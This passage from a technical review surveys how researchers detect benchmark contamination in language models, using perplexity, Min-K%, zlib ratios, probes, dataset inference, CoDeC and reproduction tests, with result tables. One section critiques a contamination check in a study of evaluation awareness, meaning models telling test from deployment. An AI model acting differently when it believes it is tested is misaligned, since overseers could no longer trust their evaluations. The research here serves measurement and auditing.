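Repetition should matter for the same reason. Four copies of each SQuAD question, or three passes over each fine-tuning text, give the model several chances to learn the names, numbers and phrases that a paraphrase shares with its original. A paraphrase that occurs once in a pretraining corpus gives the model only one chance, and even verbatim copies that occur once are often undetectable. No experiment so far has planted paraphrases of benchmark questions in the full pretraining run of a large model.

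### Near-duplicates

A lightly edited copy falls between a verbatim copy and a free paraphrase. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such copies of news articles, which websites often republish with small changes. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model 128 times, randomly varying which articles it saw each time. For each article, they used the models that had seen neither it nor a near-duplicate to set a cut-off intended to give a 1% false-positive rate.

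The next experiment used models that had trained on a near-duplicate of an article but not on the article itself. The test wrongly classified the article as seen in 99.7% of cases. This problem did not occur with articles that had no near-duplicates. Some near-duplicates shared only about half of their five-token sequences with the article.

The effect also appeared with simpler scores. With a cut-off meant to give 5% false positives, perplexity flagged 88% of the unseen articles that had a near-duplicate in the training data. In another run, Min-K% flagged 97%. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining didn't prevent this. Perplexity still flagged 92% of articles whose remaining near-duplicates shared 50 to 70% of their sequences.

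Free paraphrases had a much smaller effect. When the training data contained only a version with the same meaning and little shared wording, perplexity flagged 10% of the articles at the 5% cut-off. The models had seen each paraphrase only once. Liu and colleagues add that paraphrases also shift the scores under heavier fine-tuning, which fits the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The 99.7% is a severe error rate for a copyright claim about one exact article. The same behaviour is mostly useful in a benchmark audit, because a lightly edited copy of a test question is also leakage, and an auditor who only wants to know whether the model saw a close version doesn't need to tell the versions apart.

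It is hard to decide which near-duplicates count as leakage. A maths benchmark may contain problems that follow the same template as ordinary practice questions. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test question about the ages of three relatives that matches a training question except for the names and numbers. Developers are allowed to train on GSM8K's training questions, so a model could encode the test question in fewer bits even if the test set never leaked. Whether such a pair counts as leakage depends on how leakage is defined, which Yang and colleagues leave open.

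Near-duplicates can also contaminate the comparison group. If the comparison questions have close variants in the training data, the model will encode them in fewer bits, and the gap between them and the leaked questions will shrink. The auditor may then find no leakage even though both groups have leaked to some extent. Searching the web for variants of the comparison questions would reduce this risk, but a search for exact strings could miss reworded ones.

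Liu and colleagues found that exact copies leave a trace beyond the one their near-duplicates leave. In an experiment with Wikipedia text and GPT-2, a test could identify exact copies almost perfectly if its cut-offs came from models already trained on the near-duplicates. Setting such cut-offs requires dozens of specially trained models and knowledge of which variants were in the training data, and an auditor of a commercial model has neither.

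### Scoring several wordings

To detect paraphrased leakage, Ertan and colleagues propose that future work score several versions of each test question instead of only the original. If one of the auditor's paraphrases of the tank question happened to be about draining a cistern, that version might have an unusually short code and expose the leak.

The auditor would also need to test 20 versions of each unseen comparison question. Among 20 versions of any question, one will probably be easy to predict by chance, so the shortest code would otherwise be misleading. The method also depends on guessing wording close to the leaked version. Averaging over all 20 versions would avoid the bias from selecting the shortest code, but one successful guess would then have little effect on the result. No published experiment appears to have compared these options on planted paraphrases of benchmark questions.

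### Detectors that use internal activations

Another approach is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to separate seen from unseen texts using the model's activations instead of its token probabilities. Activations are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a text.

*Excess Separability* justifies this approach by arguing that a memorized text should leave some trace in the model's activations before one appears in a summary such as perplexity. The probe also learns from examples which pattern to look for, whereas perplexity and Min-K% use fixed formulas. Activations may also represent a question's meaning in a way that depends less on its exact wording, which would help detect paraphrased leakage.

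The evidence so far is discouraging even for verbatim leakage. An earlier probe had an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA with a Pythia model, compared with 0.655 for the best alternative, but a probe could do well on that test set just by detecting newer topics. When the same probe was tested on models that researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark items, with seen and unseen items from the same dataset, its AUC was 0.540 for items with one copy in the training data and 0.519 for items with two.

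*Excess Separability* tries to remove such confusions. It uses the model's activations from before the model has processed the answer, because a probe that also used the answer could learn to recognize the probability the model assigns to it. The probe would then detect skill at the task, which a good model also has without leakage. The method also estimates how well a classifier could separate the two groups of questions from differences in their text, and looks for a pattern across the layers beyond what those differences would produce.

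Under these controls, the method detected no leakage in any of the models tested, including those with planted copies. One result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 after accounting for uncertainty in the estimated correction for differences in the text.

None of these tests checked whether activations can reveal leakage when the question has been paraphrased. A probe that misses exact copies after one or two exposures is unlikely to detect paraphrases after the same number. It might do better after heavy fine-tuning, but the copyright study found that the zlib ratio and a reference model already detect much of the leakage in that case.

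## Leakage followed by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

Most of the planted-leakage experiments scored a model soon after it had trained on the leaked text. Developers usually put a model through several more stages of training before releasing it, so an outside auditor scores a model that may have changed a lot since the leak.

These later stages are usually of three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses to questions. In preference training, often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to make one response more probable than another. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Each stage changes token probabilities, so a text that took unusually few bits to encode after one stage may take a typical number after the next.

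Reasoning models add a second difficulty because they generate a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. To fine-tune one on a benchmark question, a developer also needs a worked response, which often comes from another model. The auditor has only the question and a short reference answer, not the worked response. Supervised fine-tuning typically computes the loss only on the response, with the question as context, so the question's code length may hardly change.

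### Leakage before reinforcement learning

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well detectors work before and after reinforcement learning. They used six benchmarks: OlympiadBench (674 competition problems), Minerva Math (272 problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AMC 2023 (40 school competition problems), and AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (30 harder problems each). They leaked a random half of each benchmark's questions and held out the rest.

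A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, generated responses to the leaked questions. The researchers mixed three copies of each question and response with 10,000 unrelated examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this mixture for five passes, so it was trained on each leaked response 15 times. They then trained the model on unrelated maths problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

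An outside auditor wouldn't have QwQ's responses, so most of the ten detection methods scored the model's own answers instead. For each question, the researchers generated eight responses and averaged their scores. The table gives AUCs for seven methods, averaged over the six benchmarks. The reference model was Bespoke-Stratos-7B, a separate reasoning model.

| Score | Before reinforcement learning | After 64 steps | After 156 steps |
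|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Reference ratio | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Difference from reference | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Neighbours | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Perplexity and Min-K% went from moderately useful to no better than chance, but the leaky model kept part of its advantage. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 47.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned only on the unrelated examples. After 64 steps, the figures were 45.6% and 40.5%, a gap of about five points.

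The zlib ratio was nearly useless from the start, probably because Wang and colleagues used the version based on mean loss. That version is biased towards long texts, and reasoning models' responses vary greatly in length. The result therefore doesn't show how the version based on total loss would have performed.

Scoring the benchmark questions themselves didn't work either. Even before reinforcement learning, perplexity on the question text had an AUC of 0.52 and the zlib ratio had an AUC of 0.51, so an ordinary compression audit would have missed this leak at every stage.

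The averages give each AIME test, with only 15 leaked and 15 held-out questions, the same weight as OlympiadBench, with 337 of each. But perplexity's AUC on OlympiadBench alone fell similarly, from 0.69 to 0.55 and then 0.49. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose training included more copies of the leaked questions, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.59 after 156 steps. The drop was much smaller on questions in fields such as law and history from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Perplexity's AUC on these questions fell from 0.94 to 0.89 after reinforcement learning.

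### Clipping as an explanation

The model had not simply forgotten the leaked questions. When Wang and colleagues instead gave the leaky model four more passes of supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the leak stayed detectable and accuracy rose slightly.

They attribute the drop to clipping, a part of GRPO that keeps training stable. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question and rewards the correct ones, but clipping limits how much any token's probability can change before the model generates new answers. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012, while one with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Unusual correct answers therefore gain little, and training mostly reinforces typical ones.

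To connect this with detection, the researchers define a gap, which is the average loss on correct answers to unseen questions minus the average loss on correct answers to seen ones. They derive that a small training step of size η changes the average loss for one question by approximately:

change = −η · (average push per token) + η · Cov(loss, total push)

Here "push" means how strongly the step favours the tokens of an answer over the alternatives. The first term reflects correct answers becoming more probable, and the second reflects a change in which answers the model generates. If the step mainly favours answers that already have a low loss, the covariance is negative and the average loss falls further. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping makes this term more negative for unseen questions, because the correct answers to those questions vary more in probability. The loss on unseen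 questions then falls faster and the gap shrinks.

They tested this by training with and without clipping. They also used RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers without clipping, and RAFT++, which adds clipping and weights tokens by how much their probability has changed.

| Training after the leak | Perplexity AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| RAFT | 0.78 |
| RAFT++ | 0.58 |
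| RAFT++ without clipping | 0.74 |
| GRPO | 0.61 |
| GRPO without clipping | 0.73 |

Clipping caused the difference in these runs. The researchers ended a run early if the model was about to collapse, so some runs without clipping may have been shorter, which could confound the comparison. However, RAFT still had an AUC of 0.73 after 156 steps.

The experiment supports the role of clipping better than it supports the derivation. The derivation assumes that reinforcement learning uses the benchmark questions, both seen and unseen, whereas the main experiment used unrelated problems. The derivation also relies on plausible but unproven assumptions about the size of the covariances. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that GRPO made the model more confident in its answers generally. Once the loss is low on answers to every question, it can differ only slightly between seen and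 unseen questions.

### Leakage into a model that already reasons

In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues leaked the questions at the end of training, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. They fine-tuned four reasoning models for seven passes on only the leaked halves of the benchmarks, again with worked responses.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity AUC | Zlib ratio AUC | Reference ratio AUC |
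|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| OpenThinker3-7B (15,000 examples) | 42.5% | 47.3% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The scores were weak even though the models had undergone no further training after the leak. Their confidence in their answers had risen by a similar amount on seen and unseen questions, so comparing the two groups revealed little. This violates the assumption, used in the sample-size formula from Shihab and colleagues, that leaked items don't affect how the model handles the others. If the same generalization also raised accuracy on the unseen half, part of the accuracy gain reflects real improvement rather than inflation.

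Detection again worked better on the MMLU-Pro questions, which need less reasoning. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.70 with the Llama model and 0.76 with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a coding benchmark, its AUC was only 0.57 with both models.

### Detection after large-scale post-training

Fifteen passes over a leaked response is heavy exposure, and 12,000 examples is a small training set. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested detection at a scale closer to a real developer's. They trained three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters: one with two passes of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million examples, one with DPO on 260,000 preference pairs, and one with reinforcement learning on prompts from a set of 170,000.

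For each stage, they held out 250 examples from each of four tasks (maths, coding, instruction following and question answering) and compared them with 250 training examples from the same source. For reinforcement learning, they chose only training prompts on which the model's answers received different rewards, because the algorithm learns nothing from the others. The best of nine blind classifiers averaged 0.52 to 0.53, so the groups were well matched.

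The researchers tested 13 methods. Seven scored existing text: the question and training response for supervised fine-tuning, the question and preferred response for DPO, and the question alone for reinforcement learning. The table shows the AUCs for five of them, averaged over the four tasks.

| Score | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K%++ | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
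| Lowercase ratio | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Min-K% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Only supervised fine-tuning left a measurable trace, and it was weak. The other six methods used the model's own answers, as Wang and colleagues did. The perplexity of these answers had an average AUC of about 0.50 even for supervised fine-tuning. An auditor without the training responses would therefore not have detected leakage with this score, with or without later reinforcement learning.

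The amount of training data explains much of the weakness. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples but always included the same seen texts. With 10,000 examples, perplexity had an AUC of 0.79 and the zlib ratio had 0.68. With a million examples, the AUCs fell to 0.62 and 0.56.

They also tested Apertus 1.5, an open model family whose training data include the GSM8K training questions. The zlib ratio's AUC for distinguishing those from the GSM8K test questions was 0.48 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 on the 70-billion-parameter one. OLMo-Detect had found 0.89 for the same kind of comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, so strong results on GSM8K don't carry over to every model trained on it. Differences in how often the questions were repeated or in the use of rewritten questions could explain the gap.

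### Why reinforcement learning leaves little likelihood signal

The chance-level results for reinforcement learning arise because it rewards whatever successful answers the model generates, whereas supervised fine-tuning repeatedly raises the probability of one fixed response. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, leaked maths and logic problems only during reinforcement learning. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average AUC was 0.51 for perplexity and 0.49 for Min-K%. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, likewise found that reinforcement learning on leaked questions can change a model's behaviour without a matching increase in likelihood-based signals.

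Tao and colleagues proposed a different test, Self-Critique. The auditor asks the model for an answer, then for a different solution, and compares how the model's uncertainty varies from token to token in the two responses. Close similarity suggests that the model has settled on one line of reasoning because it trained on the question. Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 in their experiment, but two of the four benchmarks had only 30 questions. In WildTrace, its average AUC for the reinforcement-learning stage was 0.49.

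### Training text or the model's own answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the same fine-tuning examples could still be detected after later training stages, and their result seems to contradict the first experiment by Wang and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, then applied DPO and reinforcement learning with 10,000 examples each. The AUC of Min-K%++ on the fine-tuning data went from 0.857 to 0.849 after DPO and 0.844 after reinforcement learning, so almost all of the signal remained.

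The results most likely differ because the studies scored different text. Zhang and colleagues scored the exact question and response from the training data, while Wang and colleagues scored new answers from the model. An old training response could still be unusually predictable to a model that has become equally confident in its own answers to all questions. The studies also used different models, scores and amounts of reinforcement learning, and neither followed both kinds of text through the later stages of training.

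An earlier experiment suggests that exact reproduction is less durable than this. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), a model had memorized 319 of its fine-tuning examples closely enough to complete them almost exactly. After reinforcement learning, it could still do so for 43 to 47% of them. It retained more examples when the training kept it closer to its earlier version. A model that no longer reproduces a text may still encode it in fewer bits, so this result is compatible with WildTrace's.

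### What earlier checkpoints would add

With only the released model, an auditor can score the benchmark question or the model's answers to it. In these experiments, both scores could do no better than chance even when the model had trained on the question, so finding no signal is very weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. Scoring the training response would be more informative, but the auditor would have to find it, for example in a public dataset of worked solutions. Choosing a threshold is also difficult. In a small-scale WildTrace test, perplexity classified coding examples with 70% accuracy when the threshold came from other coding examples, but only 52% when it came from maths examples.

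A checkpoint saved after the leak but before reinforcement learning would let the auditor test the model while the signal is stronger. In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, perplexity would have an AUC of 0.75 at such a checkpoint instead of 0.51. They therefore recommend that developers release more intermediate checkpoints.

A checkpoint from before the leak can serve as a reference model. Zhang and colleagues subtracted its score from the fine-tuned model's, which raised the average AUC for supervised fine-tuning from 0.59 to 0.80 with Min-K% and from 0.55 to 0.72 with the zlib ratio. If 10% of a benchmark leaked and scores are normally distributed, the formula from Shihab and colleagues gives the number of items needed to detect the leak as about 5,500 at a Min-K% AUC of 0.59 and 450 at 0.80. The checkpoint hardly helped for DPO and reinforcement learning, where AUCs for both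 scores stayed between 0.50 and 0.52.

This comparison may not require the exact earlier checkpoint. In the runs with a million examples, perplexity's AUC was 0.62 without a reference model, 0.70 with the original base model as the reference, and 0.74 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an unrelated model. However, all of these tests used the true training responses, which a benchmark auditor usually lacks.

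For leaks during reinforcement learning, comparing behaviour works better than comparing code lengths. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) sampled many answers from a model and from its checkpoint before reinforcement learning, and measured how much the success rate and the probabilities of the answers had changed on each question. This gave an AUC of about 0.8 on maths problems, although the detector was also given labelled examples of seen and unseen problems from the same source. The detector was weaker on questions that the earlier model already solved consistently. Those questions matter less to an audit, because a leak can't raise the score on them much.

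## Audits of whole benchmarks and released models

Pooling weak scores from individual items can reveal that a model trained on a benchmark, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between the benchmark and the text the auditor compares it with. A larger sample only makes such a difference look more significant. The methods differ mainly in where they get the comparison text.

### Comparing a benchmark with newer text

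*Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) compares a benchmark's average perplexity with two baselines. The "memorised" baseline consists of texts that the model probably trained on, and the "clean" baseline consists of texts published after the model's release. Texts in both baselines match the benchmark in source, format and length. If the benchmark's perplexity is closer to the memorised baseline, Li concludes that the model has memorised much of the benchmark.

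Li applied this method to GPT-3 and three LLaMA models. For three reading-comprehension benchmarks with passages from Wikipedia, including SQuAD, the clean baseline was Wikipedia articles created in June and July 2023. All four models showed signs of memorization on these benchmarks, though the smallest model showed less. On XSum, a benchmark for summarizing BBC news, LLaMA-30B's perplexity was even lower than on the memorized baseline. Li found no clear evidence of leakage in a small sample of quizzes chosen to represent MMLU.

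The Wikipedia comparison has the same distribution shift as WikiMIA. It also covers only the passages, because Li couldn't find new questions and answers to compare.

Newly written questions avoid both problems. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes GSM1k, a set of new school maths problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, while others did about equally well on both sets. An auditor could compare code lengths on the two sets in the same way, and school maths suits this comparison because it hardly dates. However, training on GSM8K's training questions, which is permitted, could also make its test questions easier to encode than the new ones.

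### Compression before and after a training cutoff

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how well 14 models compressed text from each month between January 2017 and November 2023. They used monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles, along with news, code and scientific papers. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size for gzip and for LLaMA-65B, whose training text came mostly from 2017 to 2020.

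| Text | LLaMA-65B, 2017–2022 | LLaMA-65B, 2023 | gzip, 2017–2022 | gzip, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.57% | 4.67% | 37.8% | 37.7% |
| BBC news | 7.24% | 7.99% | 36.5% | 37.3% |
| GitHub code | 3.30% | 3.76% | 17.9% | 16.2% |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 8.39% | 8.38% | 33.1% | 33.0% |

LLaMA-65B needed 31% more bits to compress Wikipedia text from 2023 than older text, while gzip needed slightly fewer. This suggests that the newer text wasn't less repetitive, but gzip can't measure how unfamiliar the names and events in it were to the model.

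The timing of the change is better evidence. LLaMA and Llama 2 compressed news and Wikipedia about equally well up to 2020. LLaMA then got worse quickly, while Llama 2 stayed steady on news until its cutoff in September 2022. Both models compressed the same text, so its difficulty can't explain why they diverged. But Llama 2 could have learned about the events of 2021 from any source, so the result doesn't show that it trained on these articles.

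A model that compresses older and newer text equally well may still have seen the older text in training. LLaMA's training data include arXiv papers, yet the 65B model compressed papers from 2023 as well as it compressed earlier ones. Li and colleagues suggest that scientific writing is consistent enough for models to handle new papers well.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, use compression of new text to avoid leakage rather than to detect it. They rank 80 base models, which are models without the later training that teaches them to follow instructions, on 7,000 recently published texts. Their measure is:

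compression rate = 100 · L(x) / (8 · number of bytes in x)

The tank question from the earlier example has 127 bytes, or 1,016 bits, so a code length of 90 bits gives a rate of 8.9%. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models with different vocabularies comparable. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest average rate, 6.00%. On code and scientific papers, models with lower rates tended to have higher MMLU scores (rank correlation −0.88).

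An auditor might use this relationship to look for models whose MMLU scores are much higher than their compression rates predict. Such a model could have trained on MMLU, or it could have trained on more exam questions in general. If most of the 80 models had trained on MMLU, none of them would stand out. Tan and colleagues caution that new text may still have been in a model's training data, because publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete and a "new" text may be a copy of an older one. The texts have to be replaced regularly, since later models can train on them.

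### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, combine many weak scores into one test for a whole dataset. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a suspect set and a reference set that the model has certainly not seen, and split each into halves A and B.
2. Calculate 52 scores for every item in the A halves. These include perplexity, Min-K%, the zlib ratio, comparisons with reference models and the effect of small changes such as typos.
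3. Fit a linear regression that predicts from these scores which set an item belongs to.
4. Apply the regression to the B halves, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect items look more like training data than the reference items do.

Fitting and testing the regression on separate halves of the data prevents it from succeeding through chance patterns in the items it was fitted to. The regression is useful because no single score worked on all types of text. On Pythia-12B, with 1,000 texts per group, the method separated the training and validation sets of all 20 parts of the Pile at p < 0.1. It produced no false positives when both groups came from the validation set.

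An audit of a whole benchmark can work even when the scores of individual items are nearly useless. Suppose the mean combined score of seen items differs from that of unseen items by 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.56. With 1,000 items in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/1000), or 0.045 standard deviations. The difference is then about 4.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of a few in a million.

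A difference in style that shifts the score by 0.2 standard deviations would give the same p-value. The regression makes this more likely because it looks for the combination of the 52 scores that best separates the two sets, whatever the cause of the difference. Maini and colleagues therefore require that the suspect and reference sets come from the same distribution. They suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts of a book as the reference set. Benchmark creators could hold back a random part of their questions, but few published benchmarks have such a reserve.

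*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes a later variant, post-hoc dataset inference, which generates the reference set. The auditor fine-tunes a language model on part of the suspect dataset, then has it continue the openings of the remaining texts. The real continuations form the suspect set and the generated ones form the reference set. One classifier tries to tell the two sets apart using only the text, like a blind baseline, and another also uses the audited model's scores. If the second classifier does significantly better, the auditor concludes that the audited model trained on the dataset.

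### Likelihood after another item from the dataset

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, needs no reference set at all. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how well the model predicts an item x on its own, then again after another random item y from the same dataset:

CoDeC score = share of items for which L(x | y) > L(x)

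They leave out the first ten tokens of x, where the switch from one text to another disturbs the predictions, and average over five choices of y. If the dataset is new to the model, y usually shortens the code by showing the format and vocabulary. If the model has already learned the dataset, y adds little and may interfere with what it has memorized. The researchers treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence.

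On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for the zlib ratio. These dataset-level AUCs aren't comparable with AUCs for single items. The unseen datasets were newer than the training data and often of a different kind. They included recent benchmarks, a meeting transcript and a computer log file, while the seen datasets were mostly parts of large corpora, such as Wikipedia and GitHub. The test therefore doesn't show whether CoDeC can distinguish two similar datasets when the model trained on only one.

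CoDeC is designed to respond to familiarity with a type of text. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score also became high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. They state that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning had impaired its ability to continue ordinary text.

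### 201 correct results out of 335

Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In each evaluation, they used one method to judge whether a model had been trained on a particular part of a dataset, usually the training or test split. The methods were right in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%).

The table breaks this down by type of model. The last row shows how an auditor who always answered "not trained on" would have done on the same cases as dataset inference and CoDeC. An inconclusive CoDeC score counts as wrong.

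| Method | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Medical models | Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | – | – | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 | 71 of 144 |
| Always "not trained on" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 28 | 51 of 66 | 96 of 144 |

Always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 220 of the 335 evaluations, more than the three methods got right in total, but it would never find a leak. Dataset inference found 23 of the 48 splits that models had trained on and wrongly flagged 14 of the 96 others.

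Dataset inference worked best on Pythia, where random splits of the Pile provided matched reference sets. With 2,000 documents from each of four sources, it produced no false positives and one false negative, the web pages. On OLMo 2, it flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, at all three model sizes, although those splits were labeled "not trained on". Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction. Alternatively, web pages in OLMo 2's pretraining data may have contained some of the questions, since the label means only that a split was not used deliberately.

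The Polish models, a family called PLLuM, provide clearer evidence of false positives. Dataset inference flagged the training split of a preference dataset on all 11 models, but by the study's count only three had trained on it. The others included base models from before the training stage that used this data. Since the method flagged models with and without exposure, it was probably detecting a difference between the splits. An auditor of a commercial model could run the same test on an older model that can't have seen the benchmark. If the test flags that model too, a positive result for the commercial model is only weak evidence of leakage.

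Dataset inference also missed real exposure. It detected only 1 of 12 cases in which a Polish model had trained on a fine-tuning dataset. The comparison sets in those cases had about 1,150 to 1,600 examples. It missed the training questions of the medical exam benchmark MedQA in all seven medical models, and detected training on another medical benchmark, MedMCQA, in four of the seven.

Post-hoc dataset inference failed because benchmark-sized datasets were too small to train a good generator. With 2,000 documents per source, the text-only classifier distinguished real from generated continuations with AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.90, and the audited model's scores added almost nothing. The method detected none of the 16 Pile training sets and wrongly flagged unseen Hacker News discussions at all four model sizes. With reference sets from a generator trained on nearly all the text from each source,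 the text-only AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. The method then got 23 of the 32 cases right instead of 12, but still missed 9 of the 16 training sets. GSM8K's test split was too small to run the method.

CoDeC gave nearly the same scores to seen and unseen splits. On the Pile, all its scores were above 80%, so it flagged every test set along with the training sets. An auditor could correctly conclude that Pythia's training data included this type of text, but could not tell which texts it included. On OLMo 2, average scores were highest for pretraining sources, lower for post-training datasets and lowest for benchmarks used only for evaluation, but the scores of individual datasets overlapped across these groups. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers.

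The researchers also applied dataset inference and CoDeC to released models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data are not fully public. Dataset inference flagged GSM8K's training questions on Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 but not on Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. They infer that Gemma 3 probably didn't train on those questions. This is weak evidence, since dataset inference missed more than half of the known cases. A positive result on the training questions also wouldn't show that the test set had leaked.

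### Why GSM8K was easier

The apparent conflict between these failures and OLMo-Detect comes mainly from other datasets and from CoDeC. In OLMo-Detect, the zlib ratio separated GSM8K's training questions from its test questions almost perfectly on the largest OLMo 2 model. Dataset inference also got GSM8K right, on both splits and at all three OLMo 2 sizes.

OLMo 2's exposure to GSM8K left a strong trace, and the blind baseline in OLMo-Detect showed that the benchmark's two splits are closely matched. Dataset inference also gave a positive result for MMLU and DROP, where no exposure was known. The p-value alone can't distinguish these cases, so the GSM8K result needs the blind baseline to be credible. Even on GSM8K, matched splits aren't enough to detect exposure if the trace is weak, as it was for Apertus 1.5 in WildTrace.

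CoDeC did badly on GSM8K despite the strong trace. It scored the training questions at 86% for the 1B model, 56% for the 7B model and 17% for the 13B model. For the 7B model, it cleared the training questions and flagged the unseen test questions. A likely reason is that larger models are better at using one maths problem as an example for the next, even if they have seen both. ReCaLL had a similar problem in OLMo-Detect.

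### What a perplexity ratio can exclude

Researchers often use a quick leakage check to support a result about something else. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) studied where 11 models represent the difference between being tested and being deployed. To check whether the models had memorized the study's benchmark, Manek compared their average perplexity on 100 benchmark items and 100 baseline items of similar domain, style and length. Perplexity on the benchmark items was 1.18 to 6.31 times the baseline, which Manek treats as the opposite of what direct contamination would predict.

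That conclusion would follow only if the ratio were 1 for a model that had seen neither set. If exposure saves s bits per token on the benchmark and nothing on the baseline, then:

observed ratio = ratio without exposure · 2⁻ˢ

If the benchmark text is harder to predict, an unexposed model might have a ratio of 2. Exposure that saves half a bit per token, or 20 bits on a 40-token question, would lower the ratio to 1.41, which is still well above 1. A ratio above 1 therefore rules out only savings large enough to outweigh the difference in difficulty, which nobody measured.

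The baseline weakens the check further because it came from another part of the same benchmark and shared some question text with the audited part, as Manek acknowledges. If the whole benchmark had leaked, both perplexities would have fallen and the ratio might not have changed. The ratios also varied more than fivefold between models on the same texts, so they depend on much more than the texts' difficulty.

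The perplexities themselves are more informative. Gemma 2 9B had an average perplexity of 169 on the benchmark, or about 7.4 bits per token, which is far too high for text a model has memorized word for word. The lowest average was 26, for Qwen 2.5 32B, so it probably hadn't memorized most of the items either. But an average can hide a partial leak that individual values would have revealed. For example, the average would also be 26 if half the items had a perplexity of 2 and the other half had a perplexity of 50.

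Manek also gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 questions and compared its continuations with the real endings. The overlap was low for every model, which is further evidence against widespread verbatim memorization. Neither check rules out weaker exposure, paraphrased leakage or training on discussions of the benchmark. Those possibilities matter for this study because a model could learn what evaluation prompts look like without memorizing any of them.

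### Test items that models write out in full

Reproducing a test item is much stronger evidence of leakage than predicting it well. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) looked for such reproductions in four public base models on 20 benchmarks. Each model was given a few solved examples and one test question, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out another complete test question, with all its options or context and the reference answer. The match had to be exact except for capitalization and spacing.

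For some of the benchmarks, the table shows the share of the test set that the models reproduced. OpenBookQA tests elementary science, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
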